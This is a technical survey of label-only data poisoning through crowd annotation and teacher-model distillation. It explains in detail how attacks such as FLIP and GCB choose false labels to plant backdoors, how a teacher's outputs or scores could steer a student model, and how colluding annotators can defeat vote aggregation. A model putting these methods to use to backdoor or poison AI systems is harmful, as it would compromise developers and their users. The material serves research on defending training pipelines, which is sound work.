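# Training-data poisoning through labels the practitioner does not control: crowd annotation and distillation from a teacher model

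## What does someone who supplies labels control?

Training-data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the examples a machine learning model learns from, to change what the trained model does. In the best-known version, an attacker alters the inputs, for instance by pasting a small patch onto some photographs. In label poisoning, the attacker changes only the labels. A label is the answer attached to a training input. It can be the name of a class, a score, a judgement that one reply is better than another, or a complete written response.

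The distinction matters because developers often collect the inputs themselves but get the labels elsewhere, which may be from a paid annotator on an online platform or from another AI model acting as a teacher. Either way, a party outside the developer's control supplies the label for every training example.

### How a label enters training

In supervised training, a developer gives the model an input, compares the model's output with the label, and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that the output moves a little towards the label. The developer repeats this over the whole training set, usually many times. The procedure never checks whether the label is correct for the input. It treats any disagreement with the label as an error, so if the label is false, training moves the model away from a correct answer.

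Labels can be hard or soft. A hard label for a photograph of a truck names one class, "truck". A soft label gives every class a share, say 0.90 for truck, 0.09 for car and 0.01 for deer, and the shares sum to one. The usual measure of disagreement, cross-entropy, handles both:

loss = −Σ q(c) · ln p(c)

Here q(c) is the label's share for class c, p(c) is the model's probability for that class, and the sum runs over all classes. With a hard label, only the term for the labelled class is nonzero. Suppose the model gives the photograph 0.7 for truck, 0.2 for car and 0.1 for deer. With the correct label, "truck", the loss is −ln 0.7, about 0.36. If someone changes the label to "deer", the loss is −ln 0.1, about 2.30, and the resulting adjustment is larger and in the wrong direction. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that soft labels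 carry more information than hard ones because they also express preferences among the alternatives. For the same reason, they give a dishonest labeller finer control.

In crowd annotation, the developer finds that photograph, crops it, stores it and uploads it to a platform with the instruction to choose one of ten classes. An annotator whom the developer has never met chooses one. If the developer paid for redundancy, two or three other people also choose, and a majority vote or some similar rule (aggregation) turns their answers into one label. The annotator can influence only the label, because the platform returns a class name and never a picture.

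In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The developer writes a prompt and sends it to the teacher. In output distillation, the teacher returns a written reply, and the developer trains the student to reproduce it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This requires only the teacher's text, so ordinary customer access to someone else's model can be enough. In logit distillation, the developer also obtains the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text, and trains the student to match these probabilities.

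Different outsiders choose labels at different times. A hostile company that hosts the teacher can choose each label when it replies, after seeing the prompt. Someone who tampers with a teacher and releases it for download has to choose earlier, while training the teacher, and may never see the developer's prompts. That attacker has to rely on those prompts to trigger the behavior the tampering introduced.

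### How much training relies on outside labels

Human labelling remains a large business. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that data curation and some fine-tuning methods involve a lot of human labour for initial labelling. Much of the paid work now goes well beyond naming objects in pictures. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg describe firms that contract with lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade AI models' answers. One of these firms, Mercor, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Mercor later raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI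 Training Platform* (2026). Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) reports 200,000 "earning opportunities" in the United States in 2024, but the study is hosted by Scale AI, which sells annotation and so has an interest in the number.

Teacher outputs are at least as well established as crowd labels. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) describes distillation as widely used in language model development and names DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 as model families whose developers rely on it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that machine-generated data is well established in post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial broad training, because human annotation is often costly or slow.

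Many public post-training datasets are derived from other datasets. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) started from 83 influential post-training datasets and used AI agents to trace their sources through the documentation, with experts reviewing the doubtful cases. They found 430 datasets joined by 971 links. They count distillation among the dominant ways of making such data and describe data made entirely from scratch as rare. The links cover every sort of reuse, not just distillation, and the study excludes datasets that large laboratories hold privately. Still, the findings suggest that a developer who downloads one dataset may be accepting labels from several teacher models, chosen by people two or three steps removed.

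Developers publish too little about their training for anyone else to work out what share of the labels used to train a leading model came from outsiders.

### What the attacker may want

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. In availability poisoning, the attacker wants the model to perform badly overall. False labels can do this, but NIST warns that the attacker may need to corrupt a large percentage of the examples, and the damage usually shows up in routine performance measurements. Targeted poisoning aims to cause errors on a few chosen inputs, such as a particular piece of malware that the attacker wants a filter to let through. NIST considers label flipping effective for targeted poisoning whenever the attacker controls the labelling.

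A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. NIST traces backdoor poisoning to BadNets, a 2017 attack by Gu and colleagues. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a target class. The trained model learned to assign that class to any image with the patch. On inputs without the trigger, a backdoored model can behave almost normally, which makes the backdoor hard to notice.

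Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the trained model gets right. Attack success rate, which some papers call poison test accuracy, is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants.

For example, an attacker might want a model to classify trucks as "deer" when they carry a trigger. The developer tests the model on ten unaltered images, five of them trucks. It gets nine right and mistakes one cat for a dog, for a clean accuracy of 90%. When the attacker adds the trigger to the five trucks, the model classifies four of them as deer, for an attack success rate of 80%. The developer has only the unaltered images and therefore can't distinguish this model from an unpoisoned one with the same clean accuracy.

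Attack success can also be above zero without any poisoning, because a model trained on entirely honest labels still confuses similar classes, and some of those errors produce the label the attacker wants. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) measured this baseline by training on clean labels and then applying the trigger. The model classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as "deer" but 6.1% of triggered dogs as "cat". An attack success rate of 6% would therefore be no evidence of poisoning for dogs and cats, but would be about sixty times the baseline for trucks and deer.

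### The label-only threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker and the defender can each see and change. In the label-only threat model, the developer can trust the training inputs but not their labels. The attacker can falsify the labels of some training inputs, up to a set limit, and can later give the trained model an input that contains the trigger. The attacker cannot alter, add or remove training inputs, or tamper with the training code or the model's weights.

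Published experiments make different assumptions about the attacker and defender. Dey and Islam allow the attacker 1,500 false labels among 50,000 training images, or 3%. Their attacker knows the trigger and has enough computing power and enough access to the training images to train models on them. These assumptions are generous for a crowd worker who sees a few hundred tasks, but more natural when the training images are public. The defender has only the images, the labels and, optionally, a publicly available image model. They have no trusted subset and do not know the trigger, the classes involved or whether an attack took place. A developer who mixes in gold questions, items whose right answer is already known, is better off than this defender.

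NIST uses the term clean-label poisoning for the reverse situation, in which the attacker controls inputs but not labels, as when criminals submit files to a malware database and antivirus software labels them. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed, with an attack called FLIP, that a person who only supplies labels can plant a backdoor. Read strictly, NIST's scheme excludes this possibility, because it lists control of both the training data and the test data as requirements for a backdoor attack, since the attacker has to insert the trigger pattern.

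How much the attacker can change varies a good deal between settings.

| Setting | Training input | What the attacker sets | Choice per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor poisoning | Altered: the attacker adds the trigger | The class name too | Any change to the input, plus any class |
| Crowd labelling | Untouched | A class name | One of ten, if there are ten classes |
| Preference labelling or scoring | Prompt and answers untouched | Which answer is better, or a score | One of two, or a point on a scale |
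| Logit distillation | Prompt untouched | A probability for every token at every position | Thousands of numbers per position |
| Output distillation | Prompt untouched | The whole reply | Any text |

The last row uses "label" in a very broad sense, for a whole reply. With ten classes, an attacker can choose from nine false labels. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 to the power of 200 possible replies of 200 tokens, which is a one followed by a thousand zeros. Almost all of these are gibberish, but among the sensible ones the attacker can choose an otherwise good answer that contains a slanted argument, a flaw in a piece of code or a habit of phrasing.

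A student language model predicts each token from the prompt and the reply so far. In output distillation the teacher wrote that reply, so from the second token onwards part of the student's input comes from an outsider. The assumption that inputs are trustworthy therefore holds only for the prompt. On-policy distillation, which Song and Zheng survey, avoids this particular problem because the student writes the reply and the teacher supplies guidance on it.

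Having more room to shape the labels does not always make an attack more successful. Mansurov and colleagues planted a backdoor in teacher models and found that it hardly reached students trained on the teachers' text, but often reached students trained to match the teachers' probabilities. However, the teachers were answering ordinary prompts, so the experiment did not test what an attacker could do by composing each reply to influence the student.

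Limiting what a supplier can send back does not guarantee safety either. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a setup in which the student model writes every answer and an outside model returns only a score. The scoring model was instructed to add 5% of the full scale when a good answer showed a chosen feature, such as a particular style of quotation mark, and to subtract 5% when it showed the alternative. Across eight combinations of student and test set, the students' agreement with the chosen feature rose by between 6.0 and 64.9 percentage points compared with students trained on unaltered scores, while their performance on the tasks barely changed. Li and colleagues designed this as a watermark, so that a provider can recognise models trained on its feedback, and the students were small (8 billion and 1.5 billion parameters). I would not read it as a demonstrated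 attack, but a provider with worse intentions could use the same method.

Firms that supply labels may also supply inputs. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a school social worker in Tampa who belongs to a team of 40 Mercor contractors. Her team writes prompts about fictional cases, and another team reviews the model's answers. Only the reviewers fit the label-only description, because the social worker's team supplies the inputs. A developer who buys both services from one firm can therefore trust less of its data than the threat model assumes.

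### Why clean inputs are false comfort

A developer who controls the inputs can compare each file with the original, remove duplicates, search the images for odd patches, and filter the prompts for suspicious phrases. A label-poisoned dataset passes all of these checks because its inputs are unchanged. The trigger need not appear in the training set, since the attacker can first introduce it in an input after deployment.

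Jha and colleagues call the resulting confidence a "false sense of security" and found it in the research literature as well as in practice. Several earlier papers had treated distillation itself as a defence against backdoors, on the grounds that the student trains only on clean images. But the teacher still determines what the student learns about those images.

Checking labels one at a time is better than checking only the inputs, but a single false label doesn't show whether the annotator intended it. Crowd labels are noisy even without an attack. Annotators differ in skill, hurry through tasks and misread blurry pictures, so a truck labelled "deer" looks like a mistake. Jha and colleagues argue that this noise makes it easy for colluding annotators to go unnoticed.

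## Can false labels alone plant a backdoor?

In the BadNets attack, the model learns the trigger from training photographs that contain it. An attacker who changes only labels cannot add such photographs, but still needs the model to respond to the trigger as planned.

Ordinary photographs can already contain something that works as a trigger. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (Rong et al., 2024) gives a simple example. If every training picture taken on a cloudy day has the same false label, such as "deer", the model may learn to associate clouds with that label. The attacker can then show it a truck under a cloudy sky, and the model may classify the truck as a deer.

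FLIP, a more ambitious attack by Jha and colleagues, lets the attacker choose the trigger first, such as a faint pattern of waves, and then work out which ordinary photographs to mislabel so that the model will respond to it. This works because every training image adjusts the same weights. If the mislabelled photographs push the weights in roughly the same direction as photographs containing the trigger would have, the model ends up with roughly the same backdoor.

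### From spam filters to street scenes

Attacks on labels are older than backdoors. According to *BadLabel* (2023), Barreno and colleagues attacked spam filtering in 2010 by labelling harmless emails as spam. A year later, Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. They tried both random label flips and flips chosen to do damage. The chosen flips worked even against classifiers trained to tolerate bad data, according to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020).

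Later researchers looked for better ways to choose which labels to flip. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) assumes an attacker who knows the classifier and the training data perfectly, and for whom every flip is equally difficult. One of its methods treats labels as continuous, so the attacker can adjust them gradually in whichever direction raises the test error. FLIP uses a similar technique on deep networks. But the early attacks had no trigger and caused errors on unaltered inputs.

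Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked multi-label classifiers, which list all the objects in a picture. A combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, served as the trigger. The attacker finds the training pictures that contain the whole combination and falsifies their labels. Whenever the combination appears, the trained model may then miss an object, report one that isn't there, or give one the wrong name. The attacker needs no optimisation but has to find a scene that contains the right objects. Rong and colleagues point out that the attacker cannot turn an arbitrary picture into a triggered one.

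The attack also makes the model noticeably worse. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, ran it on a standard collection of everyday photographs with 5% of the labels poisoned. It succeeded 87.5% of the time, but the model's average precision on the source class (the class whose pictures the attacker wants misread) fell by around 20%. The method also has no real equivalent when each picture gets only one label. The attacker can then only give the target label to random pictures from the source class, which is the baseline that Jha and colleagues set out to beat.

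### How FLIP chooses the labels

Jha and colleagues did most of their work on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. In the main experiments the source class is "truck" and the target class is "deer". Ideally, the attacker would solve two nested problems:

choose labels y to maximise: attack success(θ_y) + λ · clean accuracy(θ_y)

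where θ_y = the weights that minimise the training loss on the clean images with labels y

The inner problem is the developer's ordinary training run, and the outer problem is the attacker's search for labels, where λ sets how much clean accuracy matters to the attacker. Trial and error is impractical because ten classes and 50,000 images allow 10 to the power of 50,000 labellings, and testing each one takes a full training run. Calculating how a small change in each label would affect the final model is also impractical, because the calculation has to pass back through every step of training. FLIP approximates the solution in three stages.

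The attacker first trains a model that has a conventional backdoor. Jha and colleagues call this model the expert. To train it, they copied all 5,000 truck images in the training set, put the trigger on the copies, labelled them "deer" and added them to the data. The developer never receives the expert. The attacker uses it only to record how a network's weights change while it learns the backdoor, so the attacker saves the weights at intervals, along with the batches of images used at each step.

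**Trajectory matching.** The attacker next gives every clean training image an adjustable soft label, starting close to the true one. From one of the saved sets of weights, θ, the attacker takes two separate training steps. One uses the expert's original batch, triggered trucks included, and leads to weights θ′. The other uses the same batch with each triggered truck replaced by its clean version and with the adjustable soft labels, and leads to weights φ′. The matching loss is

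loss = ‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of the differences over all weights. Suppose a network has only two weights. The expert's step changes them by 0.3 and 0.4, and the step on clean images changes them by 0.3 and 0.1. The two results differ by 0 and 0.3, so the loss is 0.09 / 0.25, or 0.36. A loss of 0 would mean that the clean images had exactly reproduced the expert's step. The denominator is there because steps early in training are much larger than later ones and would otherwise dominate the search.

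The attacker adjusts the soft labels to reduce this loss, then repeats the process at another saved point, passing through the whole dataset many times. Each adjustment requires backpropagating through only one training step, which keeps the computation manageable. If the loss were zero at every step, a model trained on the clean images with these labels would follow the expert exactly. In practice the match is imperfect and the developer's model drifts from the expert's path, so the attack works only if the drift stays small enough.

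**Rounding.** A crowd worker can return only a class name, so the attacker must convert the soft labels into hard ones. Each soft label is stored as ten raw scores, one per class. FLIP ranks the images by the highest score for any wrong class minus the score for the correct class. If a truck image has 3.1 for deer, 2.0 for truck and less for everything else, its rank score is 1.1. The attacker relabels the m highest-ranked images, each with its highest-scoring wrong class. The rest keep their true labels. A larger m makes the attack stronger but lowers clean accuracy more, so m controls this tradeoff in place of λ. A variant for distillation, softFLIP, skips the rounding.

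This procedure can flip labels on images other than trucks, and it can change them to labels other than "deer". Dey and Islam examined the 1,500 flipped labels that the inventors released for this attack. They found that 1,297 were on trucks and that 1,209 had been changed to "deer". Inspecting only the trucks labelled "deer" would therefore miss part of the attack.

FLIP also takes little compute. Jha and colleagues used 50 experts in their main experiments but found that one was enough for 98.0% attack success with 1,000 flipped labels. They estimate that training a single expert takes about 10 minutes on one graphics processor and that computing the labels takes another 40.

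### Why clean images can imitate triggered ones

The matching loss has a simpler form that helps to explain the attack. A training step moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and strength of the change for each weight. Both steps start from the same weights and use the same learning rate, so the learning rate cancels:

loss = ‖G − H‖² / ‖G‖²

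Here G is the gradient from the batch with triggered images, and H is the gradient from the clean images with the attacker's labels. The attacker tries to make H similar to G.

With the cross-entropy loss, a single image contributes

Σ (p(c) − q(c)) · ∇z(c)

to the gradient. As before, p(c) is the model's probability and q(c) the label's share for class c, while ∇z(c) is the change in weights that would raise the model's score for class c on that image. The image and the current weights fix p(c) and ∇z(c), and the attacker can touch neither. But q(c) is the label. By choosing it, the attacker decides how strongly each image pushes the weights, and towards which classes. A batch of 256 images with ten classes offers 2,304 adjustable numbers (nine per image, since the shares must sum to one). The network that Jha and colleagues used most, ResNet-32, has about half a million weights, so an exact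 match is usually out of reach. The attacker is looking for a mixture of ordinary images that adds up to something close.

Jha and colleagues tracked the gradient produced by their labels during training. At first, it pointed in much the same direction as the gradient from clean images with true labels. After about 200 batches, a little less than one pass through the data, it switched abruptly towards the expert's gradient, and the matching loss dropped at the same time. They also found that the mislabelled images began to merge with the deer in the network's internal representation, the numbers it computes before choosing a class.

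These measurements are observations of a training run and do not prove that the change in direction created the backdoor, but two comparisons make that explanation more convincing. First, Jha and colleagues relabelled the trucks whose pixels most resemble the trigger. With 1,000 flips, this achieved 17.9% attack success, hardly better than relabelling trucks at random, so FLIP must be finding something other than visible similarity to the trigger. Second, they varied how long the expert trained before the matching began. Labels from an expert with random weights achieved 12.1% attack success at 1,000 flips. Training the expert for one pass through the data raised this to 85.0%, and five passes raised it to 98.0%. The useful information evidently comes from a network that has started to learn the backdoor.

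### Results on CIFAR-10

When 1,000 of the 50,000 labels (2%) were false, the trained ResNet-32 classified 99.4% of trucks with the sinusoidal (wave-pattern) trigger as deer. Clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 90.68%. A developer who trains only on the poisoned labels wouldn't have the higher figure for comparison and might easily accept the result.

Flipping the same number of labels at random works much less well. Relabelling 1,000 random trucks as deer gave 16.2% attack success, and the attacker needed 5,000 flips to reach 94.9%, which lowered clean accuracy to 82.97%. The 94.9% overstates how well random flipping plants a backdoor, because the training set contains only 5,000 trucks. At 5,000 flips every truck is labelled "deer", so the model has no reason to call anything a truck, with or without a trigger. The loss of about nine points in clean accuracy fits this, since trucks are one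 of the ten classes. With fewer flips, attack success roughly follows the share of trucks relabelled, at 16.2% for a fifth and 42.9% for half. Random flipping teaches the model to confuse trucks with deer, and the trigger contributes little or nothing.

FLIP's labels, by contrast, can make the model respond to a trigger while it still recognises most ordinary trucks. The trigger can also work on other classes. When Jha and colleagues designed labels for a trigger meant to work on every class except deer, the attack succeeded 88.9% of the time with 1,000 flipped labels and 95.6% with 1,500.

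The results vary widely with the trigger, model and dataset. All figures below are averages over ten training runs. The attacker's expert has the same architecture as the victim, the model the developer trains.

| Dataset and victim model | Trigger | Clean accuracy, no flips → 1,500 flips | Attack success at 300 flips | At 1,000 | At 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | Sinusoidal | 92.4% → 89.9% | 54.9% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
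| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | Patch in each corner | 92.5% → 89.9% | 95.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | Three pixels | 92.6% → 88.9% | 6.0% | 21.2% | 29.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Sinusoidal | 94.1% → 92.2% | 32.2% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | Sinusoidal | 93.0% → 90.4% | 9.2% | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | Sinusoidal | 79.0% → 76.6% | 24.7% | 82.2% | 95.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Sinusoidal | 61.6% → 60.9% | 31.6% | 51.8% or 56.0% | 57.0% |

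The attack was most efficient with the corner patches, also called the Turner trigger. With 300 false labels, 0.6% of the total, it succeeded 95.3% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

### Where FLIP is weaker

The three-pixel trigger is close to a failure. It reached 29.9% at 1,500 flips, not far above the 23.0% that random relabelling achieved with the sinusoidal trigger, and FLIP's clean accuracy was lower. Jha and colleagues attribute the differences between triggers to their strength. The sinusoidal pattern changes pixels across the whole image and the patches add sharp contrast in four places, while this one recolours three pixels. A plausible reason is that mixtures of ordinary photographs have little in common with three particular coloured dots.

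VGG-19, an older and much larger network with about 144 million weights, was harder to poison than either ResNet. With 1,000 flips, labels designed on a ResNet-32 gave 47.5% attack success on VGG-19, almost exactly the same as labels designed on VGG-19, so a poor match between the attacker's expert and the victim does not explain the difficulty. Matching the architecture did not always help with ResNets either. At 1,500 flips, labels from a ResNet-32 expert gave 98.0% attack success on a ResNet-18, compared with 82.4% for labels from a ResNet-18 expert. Jha and colleagues infer that there may be some intrinsic relationship between the trigger and particular images in the dataset. Their attack is indeed less effective when the attacker can see only part of that dataset.

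On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the attack aimed to make the model classify tarantulas as American alligators. Increasing the number of flips from 500 to 1,500 raised attack success only from 56.0% to 57.0%. (The published tables disagree on the result for 1,000 flips, so two figures appear above.) Each class has only 500 images, so at 1,500 flips at least 1,000 of the false labels must be on images of something other than tarantulas.

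The vision transformer experiment may be the closest to common practice today, since developers often download a large pretrained network and train only its last layer on their own labels. Jha and colleagues did this with a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, using false labels designed on a small ResNet-32. The attack succeeded 31.1% of the time with 1,000 flipped labels and 40.2% with 1,500, while clean accuracy stayed above 94%. A 40% success rate can be a serious problem, but it is far below 99.4%. The false labels could not alter the frozen layers, so the attack could use only features the network had already learned. The experiment does not separate the effect of this limitation from that of designing the labels on a different model, so an attacker who designed them on the transformer might do better.

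### An independent reproduction

Dey and Islam repeated part of this work to test defences. Trained on clean labels, their ResNet-32 reached 92.57% accuracy, compared with 92.38% in the original. With the sinusoidal trigger and 1,500 flipped labels, they measured 99.73% attack success and 89.47% clean accuracy over three training runs, compared with 99.8% and 89.87% in the original.

For trucks and deer, Dey and Islam used the label set that Jha and colleagues had released, so this result confirms what the labels do to a newly trained model but does not test the procedure for finding them. The other three class pairs are better evidence for the procedure because Dey and Islam ran the FLIP pipeline themselves. They aimed to have cars classified as trucks, cats as dogs and dogs as cats, and attack success ranged from 94.4% to 99.4%. Ordinary confusion between the classes explains very little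 of that success, even for dogs and cats.

Dey and Islam did not reproduce the result for the Turner trigger. They measured 32.4% attack success, compared with 99.9% in the original paper, although clean accuracy agreed almost exactly. However, they put a patch in one corner of the image, while Jha and colleagues put one in each of the four corners. The original design used four so that the trigger would survive random cropping during training. Because the triggers differed, the low figure does not count as a failed replication of the published attack, but the published result still lacks independent confirmation. Dey and Islam did not test other datasets, architectures or numbers of flips, so their work doesn't settle anything about the weaker cases either.

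### Later attacks and larger datasets

Two later attacks derive the trigger from the data, which makes the attacker's task easier. Rong and colleagues compute a weighted sum of the pixels in the bottom-right corner of each image (a 3-by-3 square on CIFAR-10) and relabel the 5% of images with the highest sums. To activate the backdoor, the attacker can then use an image that already has a high sum or slightly alter those few pixels in any other image. The method requires no expert and no knowledge of the victim's architecture.

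With 5% false labels on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 assigned the attacker's class to 89.9% of the naturally triggered images but only 48.2% of the altered ones. For a small vision transformer, the rates were 62.7% and 39.1%. Rong and colleagues expect that heavier data augmentation (random changes to the images during training) could disrupt the attack. They tested only CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

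Xu and colleagues report much stronger results with a method called GCB. They train a generator, a network that edits pictures and has a two-position switch. A second network penalises edits that look unlike real photographs, and a third predicts the switch's position from the edited picture. All three also receive the picture's true class. This training steers the generator towards a feature, such as background colour, that varies naturally within every class, is easy for a network to detect, and has little to do with what the picture shows. The attacker then scores the real training images with the third network, relabels those with the strongest version of the feature, and later uses the generator to add the feature to new pictures.

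They also give a lower bound on how often this works:

attack success ≥ 1 − δ − ε

Here δ is how often the trained model fails to give the target label to pictures like the relabelled ones, and ε is the total variation distance between those pictures and the edited ones. This distance is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any property. If the model fails on 3% and the distance is 0.05, the attack succeeds at least 92% of the time. If the generator's edited pictures differ too much from the relabelled photographs, the bound doesn't guarantee that training on those photographs will give the attacker any success.

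On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues report 98.5% attack success after relabelling 0.1% of the images outside the target class, or about 45 images. On CIFAR-100, the same rate gave 45.9% success, and 0.5% gave 92.1%. They also applied the approach to image regression, where a model predicts a number, and segmentation, where it marks out regions.

This efficiency comes with a less convenient trigger. GCB finds the feature itself, so the attacker cannot choose a particular sticker or pattern. To add the feature, the attacker has to run the picture through the generator, which in the experiments also received the picture's true class. A person uploading a photograph of a truck can easily supply that class, but supplying it is harder in an attack that has to run automatically or in front of a camera.

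Xu and colleagues also dispute how well FLIP works across architectures and datasets. They found it highly sensitive to the victim's architecture and unsuccessful on MNIST, Tiny-ImageNet and a set of traffic signs. Averaged over their six datasets, clean accuracy typically fell by more than eight points before attack success passed 50%. These results are hard to reconcile with the good transfer between ResNets that Jha and colleagues report, or with their 57.0% attack success on Tiny-ImageNet for a loss of less than one point of accuracy. Part of the difference must come from the task. Xu and colleagues require the trigger to work on every class except the target, while most of the original experiments attack a single class, which is easier. Xu and colleagues are also testing a competitor to their own method. Still, their explanation for MNIST fits the account of how FLIP works. They argue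 that plain grey digits vary too little for any combination of them to imitate a wave pattern.

Xu and colleagues tested their attack on six datasets, including ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes. They claim at least 90% attack success on all six, with clean accuracy falling by no more than one percentage point and at most 0.5% of the labels outside the target class changed. On ImageNet-1K, changing 0.5% would mean more than 6,000 false labels. This test is far larger than any published for FLIP, but the evidence comes from the attack's inventors.

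## How much of a crowd must an attacker control?

The main FLIP results are for an attacker who can falsify any label in the training set. An annotator on a labelling platform answers only the tasks the platform assigns, and the developer may give each task to several people. An attacker therefore has to be assigned suitable images and then outvote anyone else who labels them.

### Counting votes

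Developers pay for several answers to the same question mostly to guard against ordinary mistakes. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) describes the workforce on open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk as large, anonymous and transient, which makes it hard to build trust in any one worker. Most developers rely on redundancy instead and pay every worker, whatever the answer.

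Majority vote is the simplest way to combine annotators' answers. Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time on a two-class question and they err independently. A majority vote of three is then right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2), and a majority vote of five is right 94.2% of the time.

But a majority vote gives a careless guesser as much say as an expert. For two-class tasks, Karger and colleagues summarise the quality of a crowd in one number:

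q = average of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the probability that a given worker answers correctly. A worker who guesses contributes 0 to the average q, and one who is always right contributes 1. To keep the error rate below ε with the worst-case crowd of quality q, the number of labels per task must grow as (1/q²) · log(1/ε) under majority vote. The weighted method that Karger and colleagues propose needs only (1/q) · log(1/ε), up to a constant factor. If 30% of workers are always right and the rest guess, q is 0.3, so 1/q² is about 11 and 1/q is about 3.

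### Weighting votes by reliability

To weight votes properly, a developer has to know how reliable each annotator is. The Dawid-Skene model estimates this from the annotators' answers alone. Dawid and Skene devised it in 1979 to combine several clinicians' classifications of the same patients.

In the simplest version, which Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, call the single-coin model, each annotator has one accuracy for all tasks, spreads wrong answers evenly over the wrong classes, and errs independently of everyone else. The usual calculation is a loop:

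1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they agree with the provisional answers.
3. Recompute the answers, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers settle.

With M classes, the best weight for a vote from an annotator of accuracy p is

weight = ln( (M − 1) · p / (1 − p) )

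With ten classes, an annotator who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of about 5.1, and one who is right half the time gets 2.2. If the first calls a photograph "truck" and two of the second kind call it "deer", "truck" wins by 5.1 to 4.4, although a simple majority vote would have chosen "deer". A random guesser, who is right 10% of the time, gets a weight of zero.

The full model also keeps separate error rates for each true class, so it can account for an annotator who labels trucks well but confuses cats with dogs. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, with three labels per item and two classes. When error rates differed between the classes, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels. Majority vote and a vote weighted by one reliability score per annotator both recovered 79.4%.

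An adversary who simply gives wrong answers poses little problem for this method. On a two-class question, the adversary's weight turns negative once their estimated accuracy falls below one half, so their vote counts as evidence for the other class.

### When annotators coordinate

The method works only if annotators make their errors independently. With ten classes, two annotators who are each 90% accurate would both call a given truck a deer by accident about once in 8,100 times. When two out of three choose "deer", the method treats their agreement as strong evidence, even though it is no evidence if they arranged the answer beforehand. The method also counts the honest third annotator's answer as a mistake and gives that annotator less weight on other images.

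Colluding annotators can label most images correctly, because a backdoor attacker needs false labels on only a minority of them. Someone who answers eight tasks in ten correctly and gives the agreed false class on the other two looks about 80% accurate, and some honest annotators do no better.

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, showed how reliability weights can help an attacker when the labels are numerical scores. One method they attacked sets a worker's weight to

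log( total distance of all workers' scores from the combined scores / this worker's own distance )

A coalition that pulls the combined score towards its own numbers reduces its own distance and so gains weight, which lets it pull harder. The test used 700 documents that 38 workers had rated for sentiment on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten workers per document. With 10% malicious workers, the average error reached 93.69. (The attack maximises squared distance, so this need not mean 94 points on the scale.)

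By the paper's formula, an attacker with 10% of the workforce controlled four workers. All four rated every document the attacker targeted, so they supplied four of the fourteen scores on each one, or 29%. An attacker's share of the scores on targeted documents can therefore be much larger than its share of the workforce.

Fang and colleagues also propose two defences. One splits the workers on each item into groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of these averages. The other estimates each worker's influence on the result and removes suspected attackers. Both substantially reduced the error.

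Simulations with class labels suggest that the better aggregation methods can withstand fairly large minorities of adversaries. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) started with a pool of 40 normal workers and 5 experts and added as many as 40 adversaries. Two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until adversaries made up around 35% of the pool, although their results varied more between runs. A weighted majority vote did worse than a plain one once adversaries reached about 30%.

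*STABLEVAL* (2026) tested annotation in which up to 40% of the annotators scoring AI systems were adversarial. Majority vote deteriorated sharply, while Dawid-Skene kept the lowest error. Every method still ranked the systems with more than 98.8% accuracy. A developer who checks only an overall result like this ranking could miss considerable damage to individual labels, which can be enough to plant a backdoor.

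Simulated colluders can also be cruder than a real attacker. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023), the colluders answered every task, all giving the same randomly chosen class. They would constantly disagree with the other annotators, which makes them much easier to notice than an attacker who mislabels only selected images.

### Guarantees against a coalition

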